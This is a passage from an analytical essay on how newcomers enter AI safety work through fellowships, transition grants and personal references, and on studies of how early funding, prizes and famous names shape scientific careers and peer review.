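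The interviews have some obvious weaknesses. MATS chose the organisations, summarised its impressions instead of counting answers, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. It also runs a fellowship that supplies the kind of reference employers want, according to its report. Still, the explanation makes sense, and interviewees also criticised fellowships, saying that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

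Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise new hires but couldn't get approval for more positions. AI companies also tend to use engineers they already employ to put safety research into their products, so a fellowship helps less in getting those jobs.

The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for routine technical work, as AI takes over more of it. If they are right, newcomers will have fewer chances to earn a first reference through a job, and fellowships may matter more. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted what employers would want.

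### Do people climb the ladder?

Most people in the later AI safety fellowships had not done another one first, which suggests that newcomers don't usually move up one programme at a time. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job, including MATS, Pivotal and GovAI. Only 80 of them (12.4 percent) had done another fellowship before, and 72 (11.1 percent) did one afterwards, including 13 who did both. In total, 139 people (21.5 percent) had done more than one fellowship.

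Some fellowships look more like stepping stones than others. At ERA, 17 of 84 people went on to another fellowship and only 8 had come from one. At MATS, by contrast, 33 of 218 had come from another fellowship and only 15 went on to one. Even the route that the *Roadmap* recommends was rare. Clay found only 13 people who had moved between SPAR and MATS, in either direction.

He thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship at a similar level. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that if a fellowship combines funding and mentorship for people changing careers, some will need three months and others six.

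Gaps in the dataset make it look less common than it is for one fellowship to lead to another. Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thinks people are much less likely to list junior programmes than prestigious ones. Some were still in their fellowship and hadn't had time to do another. But under-reporting would have to be severe to change the main result. If half of these people had done an earlier fellowship, about three quarters of that half would have to have left it off their profiles. That seems unlikely, though possible for a short, unpaid, online programme. Many fellows may have started with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, which has trained over 7,000 people, rather than with an earlier fellowship.

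An earlier fellowship may also help people get into the next one even when few fellows are repeat fellows. Suppose a programme accepts 5 percent of applicants, and 12.4 percent of those it accepts have done an earlier fellowship. If 12.4 percent of all applicants had done one, they were no more likely to get in than anyone else. But if only 5 percent of applicants had, their acceptance rate was 12.4 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the rest.

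Clay's profiles fit either case because they leave out everyone who applied and failed, including people who did two or three part-time programmes and then gave up. Researchers could tell the two cases apart using application records like those MATS keeps, although people with an earlier fellowship may have been stronger applicants to begin with.

### Transition grants

A transition grant pays someone to work full time on entering the field, outside a structured programme. It mainly provides resources, and it can support people who would otherwise have to stop. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* had awarded $5.3 million to 84 people, an average of about $63,000. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* also lists 1,359 rapid grants, averaging about $3,200 each, for smaller projects.

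BlueDot Impact doesn't require grant applicants to have taken one of its courses, but it wants "evidence that you are already moving", such as recent research, writing or technical work. Someone who has just finished a fellowship has plenty of this, while an equally able person with a demanding job and small children may have none. BlueDot may also introduce grantees to people who can offer advice or opportunities, so a grant can lead to the contacts that employers value. It can't send money to 23 countries, including India and China, which excludes many people before anyone looks at their work.

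*Career development and transition funding*, from the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a similar programme with one rule that works against cumulative advantage. Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, so it may reject promising applicants who can get equivalent support elsewhere. An earlier success can therefore count against an applicant.

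There seems to be no public data on how many people apply for these grants or on their backgrounds. Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients, all of whom had substantial qualifications or experience. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a BlueDot course. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning, and after an internship at a research centre in Berkeley she joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman was finishing a master's degree at Harvard when he received his grant, and later worked at the research group Epoch AI. Cecil Abungu, who had worked on constitutional law, received one grant in early 2020 to move into AI governance and another in late 2021 for a PhD at Cambridge.

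The fourth, Bryce Cai, had co-founded a biology software company. He planned to spend his grant on introductory AI safety projects, but SecureBio, which works on biological risks, then offered him an internship that became a full-time job. He estimates that without the grant, he would have taken several months longer to move into the field. That is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than a career that would never have happened otherwise. The estimate is also his own guess, and success stories chosen by a funder are a poor guide to what happens to most recipients.

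EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which intends to give early-stage funding quickly and accept that some projects will fail. This could give more chances to people without much of a track record, but it is too early to know whether it will.

### Known people and strangers

Reliance on trusted references favours people already close to the field, and Transformer argues that this narrows the field's ideas. Many AI safety researchers live and work in a few places, especially London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a small circle of donors funds much of their training, so they can easily mistake agreement for truth. Coefficient Giving is one of those donors and also the main funder of Transformer.

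The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academic language researchers have complained that newcomers to the topic ignore their conferences and reinvent existing methods.

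Fellowships could strengthen such fashions, because mentors usually help decide what fellows work on, and their recommendations then help those fellows get jobs. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), describes advertised fellowship projects as bets on what the next researchers should learn. If a few senior people choose most of the projects, their preferences can spread even if nobody sets out to exclude other ideas.

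A small circle of funders also gives each applicant fewer independent chances. Someone with a 20 percent chance at each of two funders who decide separately has a 36 percent chance of at least one grant. If both rely on the same assessment, the chance can fall to 20 percent. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate transition applications jointly with BlueDot, although it would still make the final decisions on its own grants. This probably saved everyone time, but one reviewer's poor impression could hurt an applicant more.

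The case for hiring known people is that they are much easier to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet an unknown applicant from scratch because "They’re literally a random person from the internet". When senior people's time is the main bottleneck, vetting strangers takes hours away from research and supervision. Working fast and sharing information easily also depend on people knowing each other.

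I find no contradiction between these two arguments.

Each organisation saves time by hiring people it knows, while everyone shares the harm from a narrower field, so organisations may hire too few strangers even if each decision is sensible on its own. But Transformer's evidence consists of interviews and examples, and nobody seems to have measured how much hiring through contacts narrows the research. The low share of repeat fellows in Clay's data suggests that outsiders can still get in, although first-time fellows may already have met their mentors at a university group or a conference.

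Two programmes from 2026 let experienced outsiders skip the junior steps. The MATS Residency will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months, and applicants need two references from people who know their work directly. The Anthropic Residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year to professors, technical founders and senior engineers, who don't need a background in machine learning. These programmes may well bring in new ideas, but they select people who have already succeeded elsewhere, so they offer little to Ben, who still has no record in any field.

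## What happens to researchers who narrowly win or narrowly miss early funding?

Researchers who narrowly win an early grant are more likely to win later grants than those who narrowly miss it, partly because those who miss apply less often afterwards. This advantage was large in the Netherlands but small, on average, across six funders in other countries. The effects on the research itself are less consistent. One American study found that researchers who narrowly missed a grant and persisted later did better work than narrow winners, but this may only be because weaker researchers were more likely to drop out after missing.

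### Dutch grants for new PhDs

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses a regression discontinuity design to study a Dutch programme that has awarded €2.4 billion since 2000. The programme offers Veni grants of up to €250,000 for people who have recently finished a PhD, mid-career Vidi grants of up to €800,000, and senior Vici grants of up to €1.5 million.

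Committees rank the applicants, and the funder pays for the top-ranked proposals until the money runs out, so every winner has a better score than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked Veni winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
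| Full professor in 2018, 10–16 years later | 28% | 19% |

The chance of a mid-career grant jumped at the funding line, and no other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly. If the winners had simply been more able, the chance should have risen gradually from rank to rank. The jump appeared for both men and women and in different academic fields.

Four years after the competition, narrow winners had received about €40,000 more than near misses in later Dutch and European grants. After eight years the gap had grown to about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the near misses, even without counting the Veni grant. The winners won later grants more often, but those grants were no larger than the ones near misses won.

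That €180,000 is 40 percent of the €450,000 gap between the best and worst applicants. Bol and colleagues conclude that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in creating funding inequality. This goes a bit far, because the 40 percent describes a difference between group averages. Even among the narrow winners, only about a quarter won a mid-career grant, so individuals varied a lot in ways the funding line can't explain.

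### How much of the gap comes from not applying

The table allows a rough estimate of how much it mattered that near misses applied less. Of the near misses who applied for a mid-career grant, 25 percent won (10 out of every 40), compared with 44 percent of the narrow winners who applied (26 out of every 59).

If the near misses had applied as often as the winners but still won only 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them would have ended up with a mid-career grant, instead of 10 percent. This would close about 5 of the 16 points between the groups, or 30 percent of the gap. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the near misses but kept their 44 percent success rate, about 18 percent of them would have won, instead of 26 percent, which would close about half of the gap. So the difference in applications accounts for between 30 and 50 percent of the gap. Both calculations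 assume that the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did, which may be optimistic.

Most of the near misses who didn't apply had neither left academia nor moved abroad, and Bol and colleagues found that such departures didn't explain the difference. They suggest that the near misses were discouraged or lacked the resources to compete. Alexander Petersen, who developed the ladder model of careers, said in Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* that the lesson for young academics was to persist. The near misses who applied had a reasonable chance, about one in four, but they may have been the more promising ones.

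The rest of the gap arose because winners did better when they applied. Their publication records don't seem to be the reason. Publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) all rose with an applicant's rank, but none rose sharply at the funding cutoff, either before or after the competition. The Veni grant itself may have impressed reviewers, which would be a status effect. But the grant also gave winners time and money, which they could have used to prepare a better proposal. Bol told Chemistry World that a real benefit from an earlier grant should be visible in someone's papers and citations, so funders should reconsider how much weight they give to the grant itself.

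*Up or out?*, by Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel, uses tax and university records to follow 3,826 applications to the same Dutch programme, covering all three types of grant, between 2000 and 2008. Six years after applying, winners were 7 percentage points more likely to be full professors and 5 points more likely to have won a further grant in the programme. They were also 6 points more likely to work in academia, so some near misses did leave. Bol and colleagues did not find that leaving academia played a role, perhaps because their study covers a different mix of grants and years.

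The grant did not bring higher pay, and winners were 10 percentage points less likely than near misses to have a permanent contract. Winners may have put off looking for a permanent job because the grant covered several years of work, while near misses had to start looking at once. Some near misses may also have accepted permanent posts with more teaching. Early success can therefore help with some career goals while delaying a permanent job.

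Gerritsen and colleagues also found that, among applicants with the same score, women and people based in the Netherlands were more likely to get a grant. Decisions near the line may therefore not have been entirely random, though the researchers adjusted for this. The committees had also rejected more than half of all proposals before giving any scores, so applicants who narrowly missed in these studies were already strong candidates. The results don't show what happens to people rejected at that first stage.

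### Do early grants lead to better research?

Early grants sometimes help people publish more, but the gains are modest. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications from 1980 to 2000 for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Winning a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 percent. A regression discontinuity and an ordinary regression gave about the same estimate.

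Jacob and Lefgren also studied NIH research grants worth roughly $1.7 million, which go to scientists at various career stages. These too led to only about one more publication over five years. A larger award doesn't necessarily make a larger difference, perhaps because scientists who can compete for $1.7 million can usually keep publishing without it.

*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same postdoctoral fellowships led to more later funding for people who applied between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of an R01, the NIH's standard grant for independent scientists, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. In 2008 a fellowship cost the NIH about $49,000, a small fraction of the value of a Veni grant.

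These estimates are less secure than the Dutch ones. Heggeness and colleagues thought a regression discontinuity was unsuitable because NIH institutes often skip well-scored proposals in favour of others that fit their priorities, so they matched winners with losers who had similar scores and backgrounds. If the institutes' staff chose promising people whom the scores had undervalued, some of the fellowship's apparent benefit is a selection effect.

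Applicants who narrowly missed funding often got training anyway, since many could work as postdocs on a mentor's grant or get money from a foundation. The comparison is therefore mostly between running one's own funded project and working on somebody else's. The effect might be larger if the alternative were no research at all.

In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) found that early awards led to more money but not to more or better-cited papers overall. They followed people who applied to the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, focusing on 814 finalists, of whom 408 won an award. The winners were younger on average, and more of them already had funding. To correct for this, they estimated each person's chance of winning from their age, past funding, publications and other characteristics, then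 gave more weight to winners and losers who resembled the other group. This method can't correct for unrecorded differences.

In separate analyses of women and men, women who won were cited more than women who lost, while men showed no significant difference. Interviews suggest why women might benefit more. Of 24 women who had won awards, 14 had taken maternity leave during them, and women praised the awards' protected research time and mentoring. But the finding depends on splitting a fairly small sample and testing several outcomes, so it needs to be replicated elsewhere.

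### A setback that seemed to help

A 2019 study of junior NIH applicants found that an early rejection drove some people out but was followed by better work from those who stayed. It covered R01 grant applications between 1990 and 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. Of these, 561 narrowly won funding and 623 narrowly missed it. The two groups had looked alike before the decision. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

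In the following year, 11.2 percent fewer of the near misses than of the narrow winners were still active in the NIH system, meaning that they applied for or received NIH grants at some later point. In a regression discontinuity estimate, a near miss added a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the system over the next ten years. Some of these researchers may have continued their work with other funding.

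The near misses who remained active published about as many papers as the winners, but their papers were cited more often. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. They received 19 percent more citations per paper in this period, and 12 percent more in the next five years. Clinical trials also cited 34 percent of their papers, compared with 28 percent of the winners' papers.

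Near misses received an average of $0.29 million less each from the NIH than narrow winners in the first five years, but there was no detectable difference in the next five. In the Netherlands, the funding gap kept growing, but the Dutch figures include everybody who applied, while the NIH comparison focuses on people who stayed active. Both results make sense if rejection does much of its lasting harm by causing people to stop competing for funding.

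One objection is that rejection may have screened out the less able or less determined people. The researchers tested this in several ways. They first compared the earlier records of the near misses and winners who stayed, and found no detectable difference. They then removed winners from the sample until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers, and among those the ones who had published most, which raised the winners' average as much as possible. The near misses still did better.

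The gap could also have appeared because winning made people complacent. To check this, the researchers compared the near misses with a third group, who had scored well above the line and started with better records. Over the next ten years, the near misses did about as well as this stronger group, which suggests that they had improved. The researchers checked whether near misses had found better collaborators, changed topics or moved to other institutions, but none of these explained the gap. Effort and determination remain possible explanations, but the records don't measure them.

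Using a regression discontinuity, the study also estimated that a near miss raised the chance of writing a highly cited paper by 6.1 percentage points. But this design makes the two groups comparable only at the time of the funding decision. If different kinds of people then leave each group, those who remain may no longer be comparable.

### Why the people who return can look better

A hypothetical example shows how rejection can seem to improve researchers even when it doesn't. Among 100 narrow winners, half write papers with an impact of 2 and half write papers with an impact of 1. A few years later, 80 of them reapply for funding, regardless of how their work is going. Forty come from each half, so their average impact is 1.5.

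Now suppose 100 near misses are identical to the winners, but rejection discourages the weaker ones most, so 40 strong and 20 weak ones reapply. The average impact of those who reapply is (40 × 2 + 20 × 1)/60, or 1.67. Anyone who studied only them would conclude that the near misses did 11 percent better than the winners, even though the average across all 100 people in each group is 1.5 and rejection hasn't changed anyone's work.

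This is collider bias. Winning the first grant and how well someone's research has gone since both affect whether they reapply, which makes reapplying a collider. Looking only at people who reapplied creates a false association between losing the grant and doing good research.

Removing the weakest winners, as the NIH study did, can correct the bias. In the example, dropping 20 weak winners leaves 40 strong and 20 weak ones, who average 1.67, the same as the near misses.

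But the correction can fail if strong winners don't reapply. Suppose that all 50 strong near misses reapply, along with 10 weak ones, so their average is now 1.83. If 10 strong winners don't reapply, dropping 20 weak winners still leaves the winners with an average of only 1.67, and losing appears to have helped the near misses. Strong winners might not reapply because they already have money, while equally strong near misses need to. This is less of a worry over ten years, because a five-year grant runs out, but it could matter a lot over a shorter period.

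### The replication across six funders

The collider explanation comes from *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication of both the Dutch and the NIH studies. Vincent Traag of Leiden University led the replication, which the journal eLife published in 2025 with three reviews. His team gathered 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders: three Canadian funders, the Austrian Science Fund, the Luxembourg National Research Fund and the Wellcome Trust in Britain.

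Across all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. Most of these programmes have no strict cutoff, because panels discuss the scores before they decide. The team therefore estimated where each funding line lay and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Among these 1,699 applicants, 20 percent of the winners and 18 percent of the losers won later funding. The team puts the causal effect at about 3 points, which presumably differs from this 2-point gap because of rounding. The other 8 points of the 11-point gap among all applicants would then be due to selection.

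The p-value for the comparison near the funding line is 0.087, which in this study means the team estimated an 8.7 percent probability that early funding made no difference or reduced people's chances. That puts the odds of a positive effect at about ten to one. With samples of this size, though, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. Even a gain of 6 points would be well below the 16 points that Bol and colleagues found.

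Traag's team also used a statistical model to look beyond applicants near the line. In the model, each applicant has a hidden "quality" that tends to raise both their citations and their review scores. The team estimated this quality from the two measures, then compared winners and losers of similar quality. An average applicant had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years if they won and a 29 percent chance if they lost. Winners' later proposals did not get better scores, and may have got slightly worse ones.

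This differs from the Dutch results, in which winners were also more successful when they did apply. An earlier grant may have influenced Dutch reviewers more because they had to judge the researcher as well as the proposal. The model relies on citations and review scores, which are poor measures of quality, and the result for review scores changed with the assumptions. The higher rate of reapplication was more robust and appeared at every funder the team could analyse separately except Health Research BC, in Canada.

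The effect near the funding line also varied between funders. At the Luxembourg fund, which encourages its winners to apply for further grants, 46 percent of narrow winners won a later grant, compared with 14 percent of near misses. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 50 percent of near misses won a later grant, compared with 38 percent of narrow winners, although the difference could easily be due to chance. This funder offers bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out, which may help them stay in the competition.

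A summary from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the project, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, reports evidence of the effect across all funders and countries. This makes the results sound more uniform than they are. An earlier conference abstract by Traag, Brady and colleagues, *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding*, described preliminary results from three funders as mixed, with one funder's results showing the reverse of the expected effect.

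One of eLife's reviewers called the evidence for a general Matthew effect "very strong and convincing". That seems fair for the finding that winners apply again more often, but too generous for the causal effect near the funding cutoff, where most individual funders showed no significant difference.

Another limitation, also raised in the reviews, is that the study followed people only within the same funder. Someone who lost in Austria and later won a grant in Germany would look like someone who never won a later grant. If losers move to other funders more often than winners do, the study overestimates the advantage of winning. Bol and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting European grants as well as Dutch ones.

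### What remains of the setback effect

The replication did find that near misses who reapplied had better-cited work than narrow winners who reapplied. Between their first and second applications, the near misses scored 6.35 and the narrow winners 3.90, on a scale where 1 is the average number of citations for a paper's field and year.

The difference disappeared when the team counted everyone near the line, including people who never applied again. The two groups then had similar citation rates before and after the first decision, as one would expect if collider bias had produced the difference. Among those who reapplied, the near misses had also been slightly better cited before the first decision, at 4.79 against 4.24. Rejection can't have caused that earlier difference, but it is small enough to be chance.

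Other checks further weakened the evidence for a setback effect. It didn't appear when the team looked ten years ahead instead of five, and it was no longer statistically significant after they removed the weakest winners. A reviewer pointed out that it seemed to come almost entirely from the Austrian fund. Another reviewer suggested a different explanation for the gap, which is that winners may be cited less for a while because many early awards require a new line of research.

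Citation rates after the second application were about the same for both groups. That reviewer also argued that this should encourage people to persevere, because the effect of early funding doesn't last. But those figures leave out everybody who didn't reapply, so they can't show that the average researcher who narrowly missed funding catches up.

The original NIH finding may still be right. The replication had no NIH data and used averages for each applicant, while the earlier study had records of individual papers and a clearer funding cutoff. Some researchers who narrowly missed NIH funding may really have improved. But there is little reason to expect rejection to improve people in general. Even if it did help those who persisted, somebody like Ben wouldn't know in advance whether he would persist.

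### How far the results apply to AI safety

People who narrowly miss an opportunity apply less often afterwards, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI safety. Ben can't tell from a bare rejection that he came thirty-first, and he may conclude that he wasn't close. One of the eLife reviewers noticed that some researchers decide after a single rejection that a funder dislikes their work, even though different people will probably review their next proposal. Many AI safety newcomers could also return to well-paid jobs in software, which makes giving up easier.

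Any one decision should matter less in AI safety because the awards are much smaller and the next chance comes sooner. MATS alone runs three cohorts a year, whereas in the period that Gerritsen and colleagues studied, Dutch researchers could apply for a Veni grant at most three times, and only in the first three years after their PhD. Suppose Ben's near miss means he has a 50 percent chance in each of the next two cohorts. If he applies to both, he has a 75 percent chance of getting at least one place, and he might be only a few months behind Ana. But he benefits from the faster cycle only if he keeps applying, and his chances will fall if the competition keeps getting stronger.

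Even small awards can have lasting effects, as the $49,000 NIH fellowships seem to have had. These are probably the closest academic parallel to an AI safety fellowship, because both support newcomers working under a mentor. But NIH applicants must find a mentor before they apply, and many who are rejected can still work with one. AI safety fellowships usually provide the mentor as well as the money, so a rejection could hurt Ben's career more than an NIH applicant's, especially when employers rely on mentors' references.

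The weak effects of academic grants on publications may not apply to fellowships. Most Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a grant could continue their research at a university. Without a fellowship, Ben may have no paid time for research at all, so getting one could make a much bigger difference to what he produces.

Collider bias could also distort comparisons in AI safety. People who return to MATS after a rejection aren't representative of everyone it rejected, so their later success is weak evidence of whether rejection helped them. To find out, researchers would need to follow all the near misses, including those who left the field.

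A study would also need about 90 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one (26 against 10 percent). A fellowship with three cohorts a year could reach that number in about six years if the study used the five closest applicants on each side in every cohort. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, as in the six-funder replication, would require about 2,700 people on each side, which would take the same fellowship about 180 years. Programmes could collect enough applicants sooner by pooling their records, provided that they ranked applicants in comparable ways.

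## How much does a prize or a famous name change how work is judged?

A famous name can greatly change how reviewers judge an unfamiliar paper. A major prize has a smaller effect on how often scientists cite the winner's earlier papers, and that effect is mostly on recent papers whose quality is still hard to judge. Newcomers' work is usually hard to judge too, but nearly all the evidence is about people who were already successful, so it applies to AI safety fellows only indirectly.

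An early grant gives its winners money and time as well as status, so it is hard to tell which of these helped them later. A prestige shock, meaning a sudden change in a scientist's standing, can make the effect of status easier to isolate. For example, a prize can't improve papers the winner has already published. If other scientists start citing those papers more than they otherwise would have, the prize probably changed their opinion of the author or drew their attention to the work.

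### What a prize does for earlier papers

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a large American non-profit that funds biomedical research. A committee of elite scientists appoints its investigators, who receive generous funding for five years, usually with at least one renewal, and add the institute's name to their affiliation. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012; journal version 2014) followed 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003.

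For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues took 2,375 scientists who had won prizes for young researchers in the same fields. They looked for a "twin" by one of these prizewinners for each of the 7,469 papers that the investigators had published before their appointment. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have about as many authors, and list the prizewinner in the same author position as the investigator. It also had to have gathered citations at nearly the same pace until the year before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues found suitable twins for about half of the papers (3,636) and compared each pair's citations for up to ten years after the appointment, excluding self-citations.

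This strict matching matters because looser comparisons exaggerate the effect. Azoulay and colleagues first compared papers published after the appointment, matching mainly on the scientists' records, and found that the investigators' papers received about ten more citations each, or 12 percent more. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage. The rest could still reflect better students and equipment, which the appointment helps to attract.

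For the earlier papers, the averages imply that investigators' papers gained about 40 citations after the appointment and the twin papers about 36, a difference of 11 percent. MIT News' *How the 'Matthew Effect' helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives a similar 12 percent for the published study.

Almost all of this gain seems to have gone to papers from the last year before the appointment, which made up only 15 percent of the pairs. These papers received about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years. Their twins received 68 citations on average, and an extra 24 would lift such a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Papers from two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain, although a separate analysis found some sign of a gain for papers that were five years old.

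Among the recent papers, the gain also depended on the type of paper and scientist:

| Extra citations per year for papers that... | | |
|---|---|---|
| appeared in a less or more prestigious journal | Less: 2.6 | More: 1.3 |
| were on a newer or older topic | Newer: 2.3 | Older: 0.8 |
| drew more or less on other fields | More: 3.5 | Less: 0.9 |
| had a less or more highly cited investigator | Less: 2.9 | More: 0.3 |
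| had a younger or older investigator | Younger: 5.2 | Older: 1.6 |

Most of these differences fit the idea that readers rely on an author's standing when they have little other evidence of a paper's quality. Once a paper has been out for several years, specialists have tried its methods and argued about its results, so they learn little more from a prize for its author. An average across all papers mixes many that barely gained with a few that gained a lot, so it is a poor guide to how much status helps work that nobody has had time to check.

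Recent papers may also have gained more citations because the committee appointed some scientists whose latest work looked especially promising, and that work might have taken off without the award. Matching on earlier citations does least to rule this out for new papers, which have had only a few months to be cited. Azoulay and colleagues did check whether the extra citations came from committee members. Earlier investigators and members of the National Academy of Sciences, from whom the institute recruits its committees, accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.9 extra citations per year.

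The award could also have helped the earlier papers indirectly, by paying for new research that led readers back to them. On the other hand, everyone in the comparison group had already won a prize, so the study measures the effect of further recognition on scientists who were already successful. A first recognition could have a larger effect.

A scientist's standing can also fall suddenly. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that after journals retracted scientists' papers, citations to the same scientists' earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10 percent compared with those of similar scientists. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. The 10 percent drop is about as large as the average gain from a Howard Hughes appointment, but it is less clearly a status effect. Someone who faked one result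 may have faked others, so readers have a good reason to trust the earlier papers less.

### One paper under two names

Experiments can isolate the effect of a name more directly by sending reviewers the same paper under different names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name on it, some only Inoua's, and others no name.

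| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

These reviewers had agreed to review the paper before they saw any name, so the names couldn't have affected who reviewed it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name even rated the figures and tables as more appropriate. The recommendations matter because the journal publishes 93 percent of the papers it sends back for revision after the first round.

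Two further groups saw a name in the invitation itself. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 28.5 percent when it named Inoua, and 30.7 percent when it named no one. The last two rates were not significantly different. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua judged the paper less harshly than those who learned his name later, and among these early-informed reviewers his disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant. An unknown author may therefore lose less than the table suggests if reviewers know the name before they agree to review.

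Huber and colleagues tested only one paper in one field, and few pairs of coauthors differ as much as a Nobel laureate and someone with 42 citations. The names may also have suggested different national or ethnic backgrounds, which could have affected some reviewers. The experiment shows that a name can have a very large effect, but it doesn't show how much a typical line on a CV would matter.

### Blind review at a computer science conference

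*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a test with less extreme differences in fame, using 500 real submissions to WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it (single-blind review), and two others could not (double-blind review).

Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had published at least 100 papers, including three or more at earlier WSDM conferences. Among papers of equal measured quality, the odds of a favourable single-blind review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of a favourable review would have about a 41 percent chance with a famous author and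 about a 47 percent chance with an author from one of these companies.

Seeing authors' names also affected which papers people offered to review. Reviewers who could see the names volunteered for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who couldn't, and were slightly more likely to choose papers from top universities and companies. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

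The study's main weakness is that it measured quality by the scores of the two double-blind reviewers, who often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was only 0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, such a rough measure would miss some of the difference, and the missed part would look like an effect of their names. Reviewers could also choose which papers to bid for, so the two groups of reviewers may have differed in more than what they knew about the authors. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how many final decisions the names changed.

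Other experiments that Tomkins and colleagues describe have had mixed results. Okike and colleagues sent reviewers an invented study under the names of two past presidents of a surgeons' association, and reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who didn't. But when the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without names, hiding the names made no significant difference to authors from the top or bottom institutions. Authors from institutions in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were.

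In the best-known experiment, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the same journals under invented names and obscure affiliations. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. The result is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, and reviewing is so inconsistent that many of those might have been rejected too. A later test at a leading machine learning conference suggested that a second round of selection would have accepted only 38 to 64 percent of the papers accepted in the first.

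### Hidden names in internet standards

Administrative accidents can also hide authors' names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organisation that develops the internet's technical rules, and anyone can send it a proposal. An email announces each new proposal and lists its authors. Between 2000 and 2003, busy staff often shortened the list with "et al.", especially just before meetings. Readers could still find every name on the proposal's front page.

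In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) studied 3,719 proposals that individuals had submitted on their own initiative. They compared cases where "et al." hid the name of someone who had chaired an IETF working group, a position rather like a journal editor's, with cases where it hid only less prominent names. When the email listed all the names, proposals with a chair among the authors were 10 percentage points more likely to reach publication than the rest, whose rate was 5.5 percent. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 points of this advantage, or about two-thirds. The 2011 journal version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

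However, "et al." hid a chair's name on only 127 proposals. Based on the 2009 figures, about five of these were published, compared with about thirteen expected if hiding a chair's name had mattered no more than hiding anyone else's. The headline result therefore depends on a difference of about eight proposals. Simcoe and Waguespack also found a similar pattern when they measured status by an author's earlier IETF publications, which makes the result more believable.

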